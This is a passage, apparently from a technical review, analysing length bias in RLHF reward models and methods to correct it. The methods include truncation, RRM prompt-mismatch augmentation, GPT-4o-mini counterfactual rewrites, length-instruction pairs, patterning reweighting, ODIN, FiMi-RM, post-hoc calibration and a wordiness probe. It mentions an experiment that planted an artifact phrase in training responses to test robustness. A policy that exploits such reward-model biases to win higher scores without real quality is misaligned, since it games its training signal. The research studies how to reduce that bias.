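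These answers were single tokens, so the experiment couldn't test a preference for length. An inherited preference also might not favor longer responses. A language model's log-probability for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, none of which is above zero, so adding a token can't raise the total. A reward model that reproduced this total would favor shorter responses.

Instruction tuning could have the opposite effect. Christian and colleagues show that the difference between two language models' log-probabilities can serve as a reward, up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the prompt. If instruction tuning made long answers more likely, the reward implied by comparing the tuned model with its pretrained version would favor them. A reward model built on the tuned version might inherit some of that preference, but they didn't test this.

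*One Bias After Another* provides the closest comparison for length, with three reward models that share a training pipeline but have different starting models. Replacing concise correct math solutions with wordy ones reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 67.7 percent for the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, from 84.9 to 71.0 percent for Qwen3 8B, and from 79.3 to 67.5 percent for Qwen3 0.6B. All three penalized wordiness, so the shared training probably determined the direction of the bias, while the starting model may have affected its strength. But Llama 3.1 8B wrote all the solutions, which could have affected the reward model built on it differently from the others.

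The results for bold text are also weak evidence of inheritance. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the reward model favored bold text 57.5 percent of the time even though none of its training responses contained any. With 200 test pairs, that is only about two standard errors above 50 percent. The starting model often used lists too, yet the reward model showed almost no preference for them, so a language model's writing habits don't reliably predict what a reward model built on it will favor.

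To test for an inherited length preference, researchers could train reward models from several starting models on the same balanced pairs and measure the correlation between reward and length throughout training. An inherited preference should be strongest early in training and differ between starting models. A length preference that comes from rewarding completeness should instead grow as the reward model learns to predict the labels.

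### Training that stops too early

In the earlier worked example, a fully fitted reward model offsets its bonus for list items with a penalty on length, but a model whose training stops early may learn only the bonus. This explanation still needs a correlated feature, because without one there would be nothing to offset, but it adds a reason why the two effects might not cancel.

The model learns the length penalty late because, when all scores are equal, the loss on balanced pairs pushes up the weight on items but doesn't push the weight on length in either direction. The loss pushes the length weight down only after the model has begun to reward items and therefore overrates longer responses. If both weights start at zero and gradient descent changes them in tiny steps, the penalty is at about one-sixth of its final size when the item weight is halfway to its final value.

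Image experiments show more generally that the course of training affects which features a network uses. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes a dataset with two copies of each image, where an added channel matched the label in one copy and opposed it in the other. Repeating some images so that the channel matched the label more often made the network rely on the channel more, even though the repeats added no new images. The experiment doesn't show that longer training would remove this reliance.

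Singhal and colleagues usually stopped training after one or two passes over the data, though they note that some of the edited datasets needed more training to converge. Longer training was possible, since accuracy didn't fall significantly in the five-pass runs for their confidence analysis. They didn't report how the length correlation changed between passes.

Early stopping may also have little effect on the correlation. In the worked example, the penalty never changes which of two responses scores higher, so the within-prompt correlation is 0.2 with or without it. With more responses of more varied lengths, the penalty could reverse some rankings and reduce the correlation. Training a balanced model until its loss levels off would show how much early stopping affects the correlation.

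### Which explanations fit RLCD

On RLCD, the balanced reward model had an accuracy of 73.1 percent and a length correlation of 0.62. A preference inherited from the starting model can't by itself explain this result, because the reward models for all three 2023 datasets started from LLaMA-7B, and the correlation disappeared on the other two. If training gradually overwrites an inherited preference, more of it should have remained on WebGPT, which had less than half as many training pairs as RLCD.

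The same stopping rule applied to all three datasets, so early stopping alone doesn't explain the difference either. It could still have mattered more on RLCD if useful features there were more closely tied to length.

A leftover imbalance would have to be surprisingly large to explain the model's preference for longer responses. If the score gap were 1 point in every pair and the reward model's probabilities were accurate, its accuracy would be 73.1 percent, the same as on RLCD. For length to have a correlation of 0.62 with gaps of that size, it would need to contribute about 0.62 points, giving the longer response a 65 percent chance of winning, compared with its 63.1 percent win rate before balancing.

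This calculation is only a rough guide, because the researchers measured the correlation on eight responses from a single language model. Those responses probably differed less in quality than RLCD's pairs, which come from deliberately contrasting instructions. With less variation in quality, a weaker preference for length could produce the same correlation. Hidden imbalance could therefore still be a contributing cause, especially because RLCD's responses are so short.

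A feature correlated with length best explains the published numbers. The reward model clearly learned something that predicts the labels after balancing, and completeness is a plausible candidate. But high accuracy doesn't establish that what the model learned correlates with length. On Stack, the balanced model also learned something besides length, yet the correlation between its rewards and length was −0.09. For this explanation to hold, the useful features on RLCD would have to increase with length in a way that those on Stack did not, and Singhal and colleagues didn't measure those features on either dataset.

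The numbers also don't show whether the preference for longer responses comes from a correlated feature or from easy pairs, since the easy pairs may be the ones in which one answer is much more complete. Early stopping could then strengthen the preference by ending training before the model learns the full penalty on length.

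## Truncating, rewriting and augmenting the training pairs

If completeness sustains the preference for longer responses that remained on RLCD, discarding more pairs by length won't remove it. Developers would have to change how completeness relates to the label. They can truncate or rewrite responses, add pairs, or reweight existing ones. These edits affect different features, and some create new features that predict the label.

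### Cutting responses to equal length

The most direct way to equalize length is to cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Singhal and colleagues didn't test this, since their confidence-based truncation removed whole pairs, but we can roughly predict the effect from the Bradley–Terry loss.

Truncating both responses in a pair to the same length removes the length gap. During training, each pair changes the reward model's weight on length in proportion to its length gap times the prediction error, so truncated pairs don't change that weight. Training on them therefore can't correct a preference for length that the reward model inherited from its starting model. Training on length-balanced pairs can, because the responses still differ in length and the shorter one is preferred in half of the pairs.

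Truncating a response can also remove the reason it was preferred. Suppose a 60-word answer with three list items beat a 40-word answer with two because of the third item. Cutting the longer answer to 40 words probably removes that item, but the label still marks the answer as better. A cut can also remove a conclusion or the final answer in a math solution. Features near the start of a response, such as a heading or a specific opening sentence, survive the cut and can still predict the label.

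Truncating the longer response leaves a visible sign of which one was longer. If the longer response won 60 percent of the original pairs, the one that now breaks off mid-sentence wins 60 percent of the edited pairs. A reward model could learn to favor unfinished text, with the same log-odds of 0.41 that length had before. It would then score unfinished responses too highly, though this wouldn't make it favor longer responses among finished ones.

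Some training pipelines cut text to fit a maximum input size. Wang and colleagues found that their pipeline had cut 2,504 of the 77,012 pairs in Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2 before the end of the prompt. The chosen and rejected inputs in these pairs were therefore identical and always received the same score. The reward model could learn nothing from them, so the researchers left them out.

### Adding responses to other prompts

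The prompt can have little effect on which response a reward model ranks higher. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six reward models on OpenAssistant, a dataset of rated conversations, then replaced each test prompt with one from another pair. The models still ranked the preferred response higher in 56 to 64 percent of pairs, about the same as with the correct prompts. In 85 to 90 percent of pairs, they ranked the two responses the same way with either prompt.

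Some preferences should hold for any prompt, such as preferring clear writing to garbled writing. But if a reward model's scores depend little on the prompt, they must depend mostly on general properties of the text, such as length.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, short for "robust reward model", add pairs that can be labeled correctly only by reading the prompt. Their method extends random pairing:

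1. Take a prompt with its chosen and rejected responses.
2. Shuffle the dataset twice and bring in the two examples that land in the same position. There are now six responses, two written for this prompt and four written for others.
3. Form all 15 possible pairs of these responses for the original prompt. One is the original pair, eight combine an on-topic response with an off-topic one, and six contain only off-topic responses.
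4. Label the on-topic response as the winner in each of the eight mixed pairs, even if it lost the original comparison. Label the six off-topic pairs as ties, with a target probability of 50 percent.

This produces 14 new pairs for each of about 700,000 originals. To reduce the number, the researchers ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the target by at least 0.2. The final dataset had 2.4 million pairs. Their reward models take both responses as input together and output a probability that one is better, rather than scoring each response separately.

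In the original data, the chosen response was longer in about 60 percent of pairs. In the new pairs that have a winner, it should be longer about half the time before filtering, because the on-topic and off-topic responses come from the same pool and each side contains as many former winners as former losers. The same reasoning applies to item count, bold text and any other property of the response that doesn't depend on the prompt.

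The filter shifts the balance further because it keeps the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong, and a model that favors length makes more mistakes when the on-topic response is the shorter one. This probably explains why the chosen responses in the final dataset were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, even though they were longer about as often as they were shorter.

Detail or item count may still predict the label among on-topic responses even when the combined dataset is nearly balanced. For example, a reward model could give every on-topic response 5 points plus 0.9 for each list item, and give every off-topic response zero.

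| Pair | Target | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| On-topic with three items, on-topic with two | First wins | 71% |
| On-topic with no items, off-topic with six | First wins | 99% |
| Off-topic with six items, off-topic with none | Tie | 50% |

This reward model fits the added pairs almost perfectly and keeps its full preference for items. If longer on-topic responses have more items, it still favors them. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their augmentation removes the influence of artifacts, which they define as response features that don't depend on the prompt. A preference that applies only to on-topic responses does depend on the prompt, so the proof doesn't rule it out.

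The method is better suited to features that have nothing to do with the prompt. In one test, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10 percent of the chosen responses before training. They then inserted the phrase at random into newly sampled responses and used best-of-N selection. The reward model trained with the extra pairs was less likely than the ordinary reward model to select responses with the phrase.

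The effect on length was large, both for selected responses and for those the trained policy generated. The table gives average lengths in characters and length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on preference pairs, which the reward model labeled in this case.

| Method | Length, ordinary | Length, augmented | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, augmented |
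|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 3,072 | 1,770 | 36.9% | 47.7% |
| Best of 64 | 2,992 | 1,770 | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| DPO | 2,416 | 1,723 | 33.5% | 52.5% |

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the policy, so the 42 percent drop in the first row comes entirely from how the reward models rank responses. Since all of those responses are attempts to answer the prompt, the added pairs must also have weakened the preference for length among on-topic responses. The imagined reward model shows that this wasn't guaranteed.

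The results with mismatched prompts suggest a reason. If a reward model applies much the same length preference to every prompt, off-topic pairs that counteract this preference will weaken it for all prompts. A preference for useful detail might remain if it depends more on the prompt, but the experiment didn't measure detail separately.

The ties contributed little. Without them, the DPO policy's answers averaged 1,722 characters, and its adjusted win rate fell by less than a point. Most of the effect came from the pairs that resemble those made by random pairing. However, random pairing didn't shorten the policies' answers on Stack or RLCD. The newer experiment added many more pairs relative to the original data and selected those that an ordinary reward model got wrong, and either difference could explain the stronger effect.

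The added pairs also raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. Accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 51.5 to 65.6 percent, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent. Off-topic responses don't train a reward model to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to a math problem, because both are on topic.

### Rewriting length and content separately

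Separating detail from length requires on-topic pairs that differ in only one of the two. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of counterfactual pair from them.

In content-fixed rewrites, GPT-4o-mini changed a response's length while trying to preserve its meaning. It could add or remove filler, repeat or condense points, paraphrase, or turn prose into a list. In length-fixed rewrites, it kept the length roughly the same but changed the content, for example by removing details or replacing facts.

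The researchers sorted responses into five length ranges and treated two responses in the same range as equally long. The ranges are wide enough that responses of 210 and 370 tokens count as equal.

The researchers used the content-fixed rewrites to diagnose length bias. Suppose a reference reward model prefers response A, with 300 tokens, to response B, with 80. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to about the length of B, and the reward model compares them again. If it now prefers B, the researchers call this a flip and infer that it originally preferred A because of length. They also lengthened B. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of its rewrites caused a flip, and 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47 percent) met this threshold.

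Kim and colleagues used these length-biased pairs for retraining in two forms. In the first, they paired the shortened A with B and marked B as chosen. In the second, they paired the original A with a length-fixed rewrite of it and marked the original as chosen. They had about 412,000 pairs after removing duplicates.

These pairs are meant to teach the reward model to reward detail but not length. If a rewrite replaces a useful fact with filler of the same length, the original is the preferred response. A reward model that learned this distinction perfectly would ignore padding but could still favor longer responses in ordinary use, because they usually contain more facts.

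The researchers compared an ordinary reward model with ODIN and with two models trained on the new pairs. One of these two started from the ordinary reward model, and the other started from that model's base language model. For the length test, the researchers used comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred the much shorter response.

| Reward model | Length test | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
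|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.9% | 48.6% | 25.0% |
| ODIN | 46.3% | 49.6% | 21.9% |
| New pairs, from ordinary reward model | 49.3% | 50.6% | 27.6% |
| New pairs, from base model | 50.8% | 48.6% | 27.8% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The ordinary reward model picked the longer response in about 75 percent of the length-test pairs, even though people preferred the shorter one in all of them. Training on the new pairs removed this tendency, but random scores would have done about as well as the retrained models on every measure. On RewardBench's general chat comparisons, accuracy fell from 71.8 percent for the ordinary model to 49.1 percent after full retraining. The length preference may therefore have disappeared because the model lost much of its ability to rank responses, not because it learned to judge content.

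The policy results are more encouraging. A policy trained with PPO against the retrained reward model beat Llama 2 7B Chat in 32.6 percent of comparisons, compared with 28.5 percent for a policy trained against the ordinary reward model and 25.7 percent for the starting policy. Its answers were also only a little more than half as long. Random scores would be unlikely to produce that improvement, so the reward model may have learned something that the benchmarks didn't measure.

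A smaller update to the ordinary reward model, using the same new pairs, left its length-test accuracy at 24.9 percent. The update used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original network fixed. The right training pairs may therefore not be enough if the update is too limited to overcome what the reward model has already learned.

### What else a rewrite changes

The flip diagnosis assumes that a shortened response keeps the content of the original. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini make this doubtful, because they require the response to be both 40 percent shorter and within the target length range. Cutting a 300-token response by 40 percent leaves 180 tokens, but reaching a range of 41 to 98 tokens requires a cut of at least 67 percent. Few answers contain that much filler, so the shortened response would probably lose some details.

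A flip might then mean that B contained more useful information than the shortened A. If so, marking B as chosen would be reasonable, but the flip wouldn't show that length had decided the original comparison. The new label also comes from the reference reward model, not from a person who read the shortened response.

Kim and colleagues tried to filter out unfaithful rewrites with a classifier that predicts whether two texts have the same meaning. They trained it on the rewrites, labeling every content-fixed rewrite as equivalent and every length-fixed rewrite as different. If shortening regularly removed details, the classifier would have learned to label texts as equivalent despite the missing details. So although it kept over 99 percent of the content-fixed rewrites, this is weak evidence that they preserved meaning.

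Length-fixed rewrites have the opposite problem, because the changed content isn't always worse. One original response in the paper discusses a musician's albums, including *The Stranger* and *River of Dreams*. A rewrite names a song from each album, which makes the answer more specific. Marking the original as better would teach the reward model to penalize detail. Another rewrite changes the musician's "fourth" album to his "fifth", and rejecting that version makes more sense.

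The new pairs also introduce a difference unrelated to length. In all the length-fixed pairs, which make up about half of the retraining data, only the rejected response is a GPT-4o-mini rewrite. A reward model could do well on these pairs by recognizing GPT-4o-mini's style. This would help explain the near-random benchmark results, because recognizing that style would help little in comparing ordinary responses. RATE's double rewrites avoid this problem in testing, and training pairs could use the same approach.

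Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the wordier version was rejected. These pairs train the reward model directly against wordiness, whether or not wordiness correlates with length. But if they resembled the earlier sample about exercise, rejecting the longer answer would penalize useful detail as well as extra words.

Even perfect rewrites would cover only the features that someone thought to vary. A reward model can still prefer bold text after training on pairs that differ only in wordiness, because bold text is equally common in both responses. Such formatting preferences are a clear exception to Kim and colleagues' assumption that any preference between two responses of about the same length reflects the quality of their content.

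### Adding length instructions to the prompt

Length-instruction pairs avoid imperfect rewrites by leaving the responses unchanged. Cai and colleagues add a length limit to a copy of the prompt and train the reward model to compare the same response under both versions.

In the earlier blue-sky example, the prompt for the 23-word chosen answer might gain a 15-word limit. The answer is over this limit, so it should score higher without the limit than with it. The prompt for the 19-word rejected answer might gain a 30-word limit. That answer is within its limit, so it should score higher with the limit than without it.

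Let x be the original prompt, x₁ the version whose limit the chosen response y_c breaks, and x₂ the version whose limit the rejected response y_r meets. The loss for the two new comparisons is

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x₁, y_c)) − λ log σ(r(x₂, y_r) − r(x, y_r)),

where λ sets the relative importance of the second comparison. Training uses these comparisons alongside the original preference pairs, which roughly doubles the amount of data.

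Each new comparison has the same response on both sides, so length, detail, item count and formatting are equal. The new comparisons therefore provide no evidence against rewarding these features, and the original pairs still provide as much evidence for rewarding them as before. A reward model that fitted all the data perfectly would follow the length limits and still favor longer responses when there was no limit.

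Cai and colleagues expect a different result because they think explicitly learning about length will help a reward model distinguish length requirements from quality. This is a hypothesis about what a network learns in practice and does not follow from the loss.

To test it, they had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once to make the chosen response longer and once to make it shorter. A model that always picked the longer response would score 50 percent. The table shows the results for three starting models.

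| Starting model | Ordinary | ODIN | Length instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |

Unlike the counterfactual retraining, this method left the reward models well above chance. The researchers also had the chosen responses rewritten at three lengths without changing their meaning. The ordinary reward models' scores rose with length, while the new models' scores stayed nearly constant. This is fairly direct evidence that the new models gave little weight to length itself. It doesn't show whether they still favored longer responses for their detail, because the rewrites were meant to keep the detail the same.

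Both kinds of new comparison are necessary. With only the chosen responses, accuracy for the Llama reward model fell to 52.1 percent, and with only the rejected responses it was 58.5 percent. The added limit always lowers the score of a chosen response and raises that of a rejected one, so a reward model trained with only one kind can react to the presence of a limit without checking whether the response meets it. Cai and colleagues found that reward models trained with only the chosen responses scored them lower whenever the prompt had a limit, even when they met it.

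Using both sets leaves another possible shortcut. A reward model could give every response a middling score when the prompt has a length limit. Without the limit, the chosen response would then score higher and the rejected response would score lower, as the labels require, even if the model never compared any lengths. The researchers report that the full method improves compliance with length instructions, so the reward models can't be relying on this shortcut alone. But the shortcut also pushes the scores of chosen and rejected responses further apart, which may account for some of the gain in accuracy.

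In a simpler design that failed, the researchers added a length limit to the prompt and had the reward model compare two different responses, as in ordinary training. The model quickly learned to apply the limits, but its accuracy on the quality test rose at first and then fell. When compliance with the limit decides which response wins, the model learns less from the rest of the content.

The full method also shortened the answers of policies trained with PPO. With the reward model based on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, average answer length was 54 percent lower than with the ordinary reward model, and the quality win rate rose from 38.3 to 44.1 percent.

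### Reweighting the existing pairs

The final kind of edit keeps every prompt and response but changes the weight each pair gets in training. Wang and colleagues study a method called patterning, which chooses these weights by estimating how each training pair affects the reward model's performance on a benchmark. Nobody has to specify which features of the pairs matter.

The benchmark is RM-Bench. A reward model that relies on style does well on its Easy pairs and badly on its Hard pairs, so the researchers aimed to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard. To estimate each training pair's influence, they sampled many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and calculated

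χ_j = −Cov(φ, ℓ_j − L),

where φ is the loss on one part of RM-Bench, ℓ_j is the loss on training pair j, and L is the average training loss. Suppose copies that do unusually well on pair j also tend to do well on Hard. The covariance is then positive, χ_j is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

The weight for each pair is

ρ_j = 1 + α(χ⁺m)_j.

Here m lists the desired changes in the Easy, Normal and Hard losses, which the researchers set to 2, −1 and −2. The matrix χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of all estimated influences, and it gives the smallest overall change in the weights that should produce the desired changes in the losses. The number α sets the strength of the reweighting. About 5 percent of the weights were negative, so the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels for those pairs. They then trained a new reward model on the weighted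 pairs.

The length-only version, included for comparison with this method, reversed the reward model's preference for elaborate responses. The table shows results from one run of each.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

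Over five runs, patterning raised Hard accuracy by an average of 14.2 points, lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0 and lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 1.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that simple reweighting by length can't match it. The comparison supports this only for the extreme length weights they used.

A pair's z is its length gap (chosen minus rejected), measured in standard deviations from the average gap. For pairs with z between −1 and 1, the length-only weight was 0.966 − 2.47z. Patterning's own weights also tended to fall as z rose, but the correlation was only −0.23, and the best-fitting line had a slope of about −0.13. The length-only weights therefore fell about 19 times as steeply.

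That slope makes the weight 3.4 when z is −1 and −1.5 when z is 1. If the researchers treated negative weights as they did in patterning, they swapped the labels of every pair with z between about 0.4 and 1. The reward model would then have trained on many pairs that marked the longer, originally preferred response as worse. That would go much further than length balancing, which never reverses a label, and would make the reversal on RM-Bench unsurprising.

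Weaker length-only weights might have done much better. If every effect shrank in proportion, weights that raised Hard accuracy by 12.2 points, as patterning did in that run, would lower Easy accuracy by about 17 points and RewardBench 2 accuracy by about 4. Patterning lowered them by 13.6 and 1.5 points, so it would still have the advantage, but a much smaller one. The effects may not shrink in proportion, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different strength could give a more stable trade-off.

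Another version of patterning set separate targets for chat, code, mathematics, harmful requests and harmless requests that sound harmful. Its weights had almost no overall correlation with length, yet Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points. This is better evidence that reweighting the pairs can reduce reliance on style without simply favoring pairs whose chosen response is shorter. However, opposite length corrections for different kinds of prompt could still cancel out in the overall correlation. This version also lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 4.3 points.

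Patterning with the original three targets did little to formatting directly. Its weights had weak negative correlations with lists and headings, but these nearly vanished among pairs whose responses differed by fewer than 30 words, going from −0.075 to −0.006 for numbered lists. The weights therefore left the association between lists and winning largely intact among responses of similar length. Hard accuracy on chat still rose from 29.9 to 65.9 percent, but RM-Bench varies length and formatting together, so this result doesn't show how much the preference for formatting changed.

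The three-target version also reduced accuracy on Easy pairs from 96.3 to 52.2 percent for harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these requests is a helpful answer, which is usually much longer than the refusal it is compared with.

Wang and colleagues traced most of the problem to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal lost to a response at least twice as long. Patterning gave these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and swapped the labels of 27 percent of them. When the researchers set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained, accuracy recovered to 83.0 percent, and the gain on Hard was just as large. The longer response in these pairs had won for a good reason, so reducing their weights and swapping labels lowered accuracy without reducing the reliance on style.

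Weights calculated for one reward model can work for another, but not always equally well. The three-target weights for Gemma 2 9B raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and by 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts, responses and weights were the same each time, so how much a data edit changes a reward model's preferences also depends on its base model and training.

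## Correcting the scores instead of the data

Some methods leave the preference pairs unchanged and adjust the reward model or its scores, usually by directly reducing the correlation between length and score toward zero. They therefore provide a second test of the preference for length. In two cases, the correlation across all prompts fell almost to zero, but scores still varied with length among answers to the same prompt.

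### Penalizing the correlation during training

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two output heads, a quality head q(x, y) and a length head l(x, y). Their training loss has three parts:

1. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum q + l, so the two heads predict the labels together.
2. A penalty, |ρ(q, L)| − ρ(l, L), pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward 0 and the length score's toward 1. L is the number of tokens, and ρ is the Pearson correlation over a batch, the group of pairs in one training step.
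3. Another penalty pushes the weights of the two heads toward right angles.

After training, the researchers discard the length head and use only q. ALBM, described earlier, keeps both penalties and adds a weight for each prompt.

Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant. With ODIN, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. ODIN therefore appears to have removed the length bias with almost no loss of accuracy.

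ODIN still favored longer responses on test pairs, though less than the ordinary reward model did. It was right on 82.4 percent of the pairs in which people chose the longer response but only 45.4 percent of those in which they chose the shorter one. The ordinary model was right on 86.8 and 39.3 percent. If people had chosen the longer response in half of the pairs, ODIN would have picked the longer one in (82.4 + 54.6) / 2 = 68.5 percent of all pairs, compared with 73.8 percent for the ordinary model.

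The penalty's design may explain this. As written, the loss computes one correlation over the chosen responses in a batch and another over the rejected ones. Each correlation includes only one response from each pair, so the penalty rarely compares two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain the overall level of scores for a prompt, so training can reduce the penalty by lowering all the scores on prompts that attract long answers, without changing which answer ranks first.

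Nobody has shown that ODIN's training worked this way, and longer answers with better content could also produce part of the gap. The result also varies by dataset. On WebGPT, the error rates Bu and colleagues report for ODIN imply that it would pick the longer response only about 47 percent of the time.

ODIN's penalty also targets only a straight-line relationship between score and length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* replaces the line with a fitted curve, in a method called FiMi-RM:

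1. Train an ordinary reward model, including its length bias.
2. Train a small second network that receives only a response's token count and outputs a predicted score. Its training maximizes the correlation between this prediction and the reward model's score.
3. Continue training the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the fitted curve. Switch between the two networks every eight steps, so that the curve keeps up with whatever dependence on length remains.

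On Anthropic's dialogue data, the fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, sometimes dipping slightly. A linear correction would subtract too little for each extra token below that point and too much above it.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on about 5,000 test pairs from RM-static. The table gives accuracy separately for pairs where people chose the longer response and pairs where they chose the shorter one. The "picks longer" columns, calculated as above, show how often each model would pick the longer response if both kinds of pair were equally common.

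| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, longer chosen | Qwen2.5-7B, shorter chosen | Picks longer | Gemma 2 9B, longer chosen | Gemma 2 9B, shorter chosen | Picks longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 61.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.6% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 59.6% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 60.1% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 54.0% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 51.3% |

FiMi-RM picked longer and shorter responses almost equally often, and its accuracy was too high for random guessing. With the two kinds of pair weighted equally, its accuracy was slightly higher than the ordinary model's on Qwen (69.7 against 68.8 percent) and clearly higher on Gemma (67.7 against 64.2 percent).

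FiMi-RM predicts the labels on RM-static about as well as the ordinary reward model does, but with little preference for the longer response. RM-static is one of the two datasets on which a substantial correlation with length remained after length balancing. The earlier suggestion was that better answers in a dialogue contain more useful detail. Detail may still matter there, but it can't account for all of the ordinary model's preference.

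Best-of-8 selection gave a similar result. The responses that FiMi-RM selected averaged 125 tokens on Qwen and 123 on Gemma, compared with 148 and 179 for the ordinary reward models. ODIN's selections on Qwen were even shorter, at 115 tokens, although the table implies that ODIN favored length more than FiMi-RM did. The two tests use different responses, so a reward model can look less biased on one than on the other.

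### Correcting a finished reward model

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of an existing reward model without any training. They treat each score as the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(ℓ).

To estimate b, they collect many scored responses and work out the typical score at each length. Their main version uses local regression. For each length, it fits a straight line to the responses closest to that length, giving nearer ones more weight, and uses the line's value at that length as the typical score. It then repeats the fit with less weight on responses whose scores lie far from the curve. Subtracting the typical score for a response's length from its original score gives the calibrated reward.

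Suppose responses of about 200 characters typically score 1.0 and responses of about 400 characters typically score 1.6. A 200-character answer that scores 1.5 has a calibrated score of 0.5, and a 400-character answer that scores 2.0 has a calibrated score of 0.4. The longer answer leads by 0.5 before calibration and trails by 0.1 after it.

Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, local regression reduced the average absolute rank correlation between length and score from 0.293 to 0.023. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character reduced it only to 0.209. But Huang and colleagues fitted each regression curve to the same responses on which they measured the correlation, so a value near zero is almost guaranteed. Accuracy is a more informative measure, and it rose by an average of 3.1 points when they combined the fixed penalty with local regression.

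Calibrating scores on the number of lists in a response instead of its length also raised accuracy, by an average of about 1.9 points. Responses with more lists tend to be longer, so part of this gain may come from correcting for length.

The linear probe in *One Bias After Another* works inside the reward model. In most reward models, the last layer computes the score as w · h, where h is a list of numbers representing the prompt and response, and w is a list of learned weights. The probe takes three steps:

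1. Collect correct solutions to grade-school math problems, each in a concise and a wordy version, and record h for every one.
2. Subtract the average h of the concise versions from that of the wordy ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents wordiness.
3. For any new response, replace h with h − (p · h)p before computing the score.

The last step changes the score by −(w · p)(p · h). The factor p · h measures how strongly the response registers as wordy, and w · p measures how much the reward model rewards wordiness. For wordy responses, the correction lowers the score when w · p is positive and raises it, by removing a penalty, when w · p is negative.

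The table shows the effect on five reward models. The math columns show how often each model ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one. The other columns give the rank correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution | Wordy, with probe | RewardBench 2 correlation | Correlation, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
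| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 0.369 | 0.441 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.267 | 0.305 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 0.465 | 0.496 |

On math, the probe narrowed the gap between accuracy on wordy solutions and accuracy on concise ones in all five models. On RewardBench 2, which covers much more varied text, it removed most of DeBERTa's correlation but lowered none of the others. The AllenAI model's correlation rose by clearly more than sampling error.

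*One Bias After Another* cites the developers' reports for the curation against wordiness used for the four newer models but gives no details, so these models can't count as examples of length balancing. Like Skywork Llama 8B, all four penalize wordy math solutions but score longer responses higher across a varied collection.

The paper treats the small increases on RewardBench 2 as the expected result of removing a penalty on wordiness. That makes sense, and it implies that the positive correlation has another source. In the earlier example of the 40-word and 60-word answers, the extra length directly lowered the longer answer's score by 0.2, while its third list item raised the score by 0.9. Removing the direct effect of length would increase the longer answer's lead from 0.7 to 0.9.

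Another possible explanation is that the correction was incomplete, because the network may represent wordiness in more than one direction. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier to separate wordy from concise solutions using h, removed the direction it found, and trained a second classifier. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.77 for the smallest Skywork model, so that model still represented wordiness in other directions. For the AllenAI model, the score fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so one direction captured nearly all of it, at least on math. Yet the AllenAI model showed the largest increase on RewardBench 2, so leftover wordiness is unlikely to explain its correlation.

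### What each correction assumes about quality

ODIN's penalty is justified if true quality has no linear relationship with length across the responses in a batch. FiMi-RM's penalty is justified if quality doesn't follow the fitted curve. Ng and colleagues are stricter than both and keep only features that are fully independent of length.

Huang and colleagues assume that average response quality is the same at every length. Length balancing imposes much the same condition on the training pairs. Calibration also shares length balancing's main limitation. It subtracts the same amount from two responses of equal length, so any point that one of them gains for an extra list item remains in its score.

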